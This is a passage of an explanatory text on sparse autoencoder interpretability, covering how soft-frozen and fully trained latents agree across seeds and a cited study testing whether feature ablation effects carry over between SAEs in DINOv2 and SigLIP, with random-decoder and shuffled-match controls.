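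Agreement should also distinguish soft-frozen latents from fully trained ones. Suppose two soft-frozen latents with unrelated initial directions both move as far towards the same concept as their constraint allows. Each reaches a cosine of about 0.6 with the concept, so the cosine between them is about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Two fully trained latents could both match the concept exactly and have a cosine of 1 with each other.

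Two latents with similar directions can have different effects because they can add those directions at different times. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested effects directly in the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed one latent's contribution, recorded how the model's output changed, and did the same for the matching latent in an SAE with another seed. The pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Across three settings, 12% to 70% of trained pairs passed.

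No pair passed when the second SAE had a frozen random decoder, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches between trained latents. The geometry makes the frozen-decoder result almost inevitable. At the layer where Li removes the latent, the squared difference between the two contributions, relative to the first, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ measures how similarly the latents fire, and r is the ratio of their overall activity. Even with the best possible r, the expression equals 1 − (cρ)², so passing at that layer requires cρ to be at least 0.87. Among 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.14, so a frozen decoder would fail however well its encoder had learned.

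The shuffled matches are a second control in which both latents in each pair are trained. These pairs failed, so the properly matched pairs did not pass merely because removing any learned latent has a similar effect. But in every setting, at least 30% of the properly matched pairs also failed, so the effects of many latents depended on the SAE's random start.
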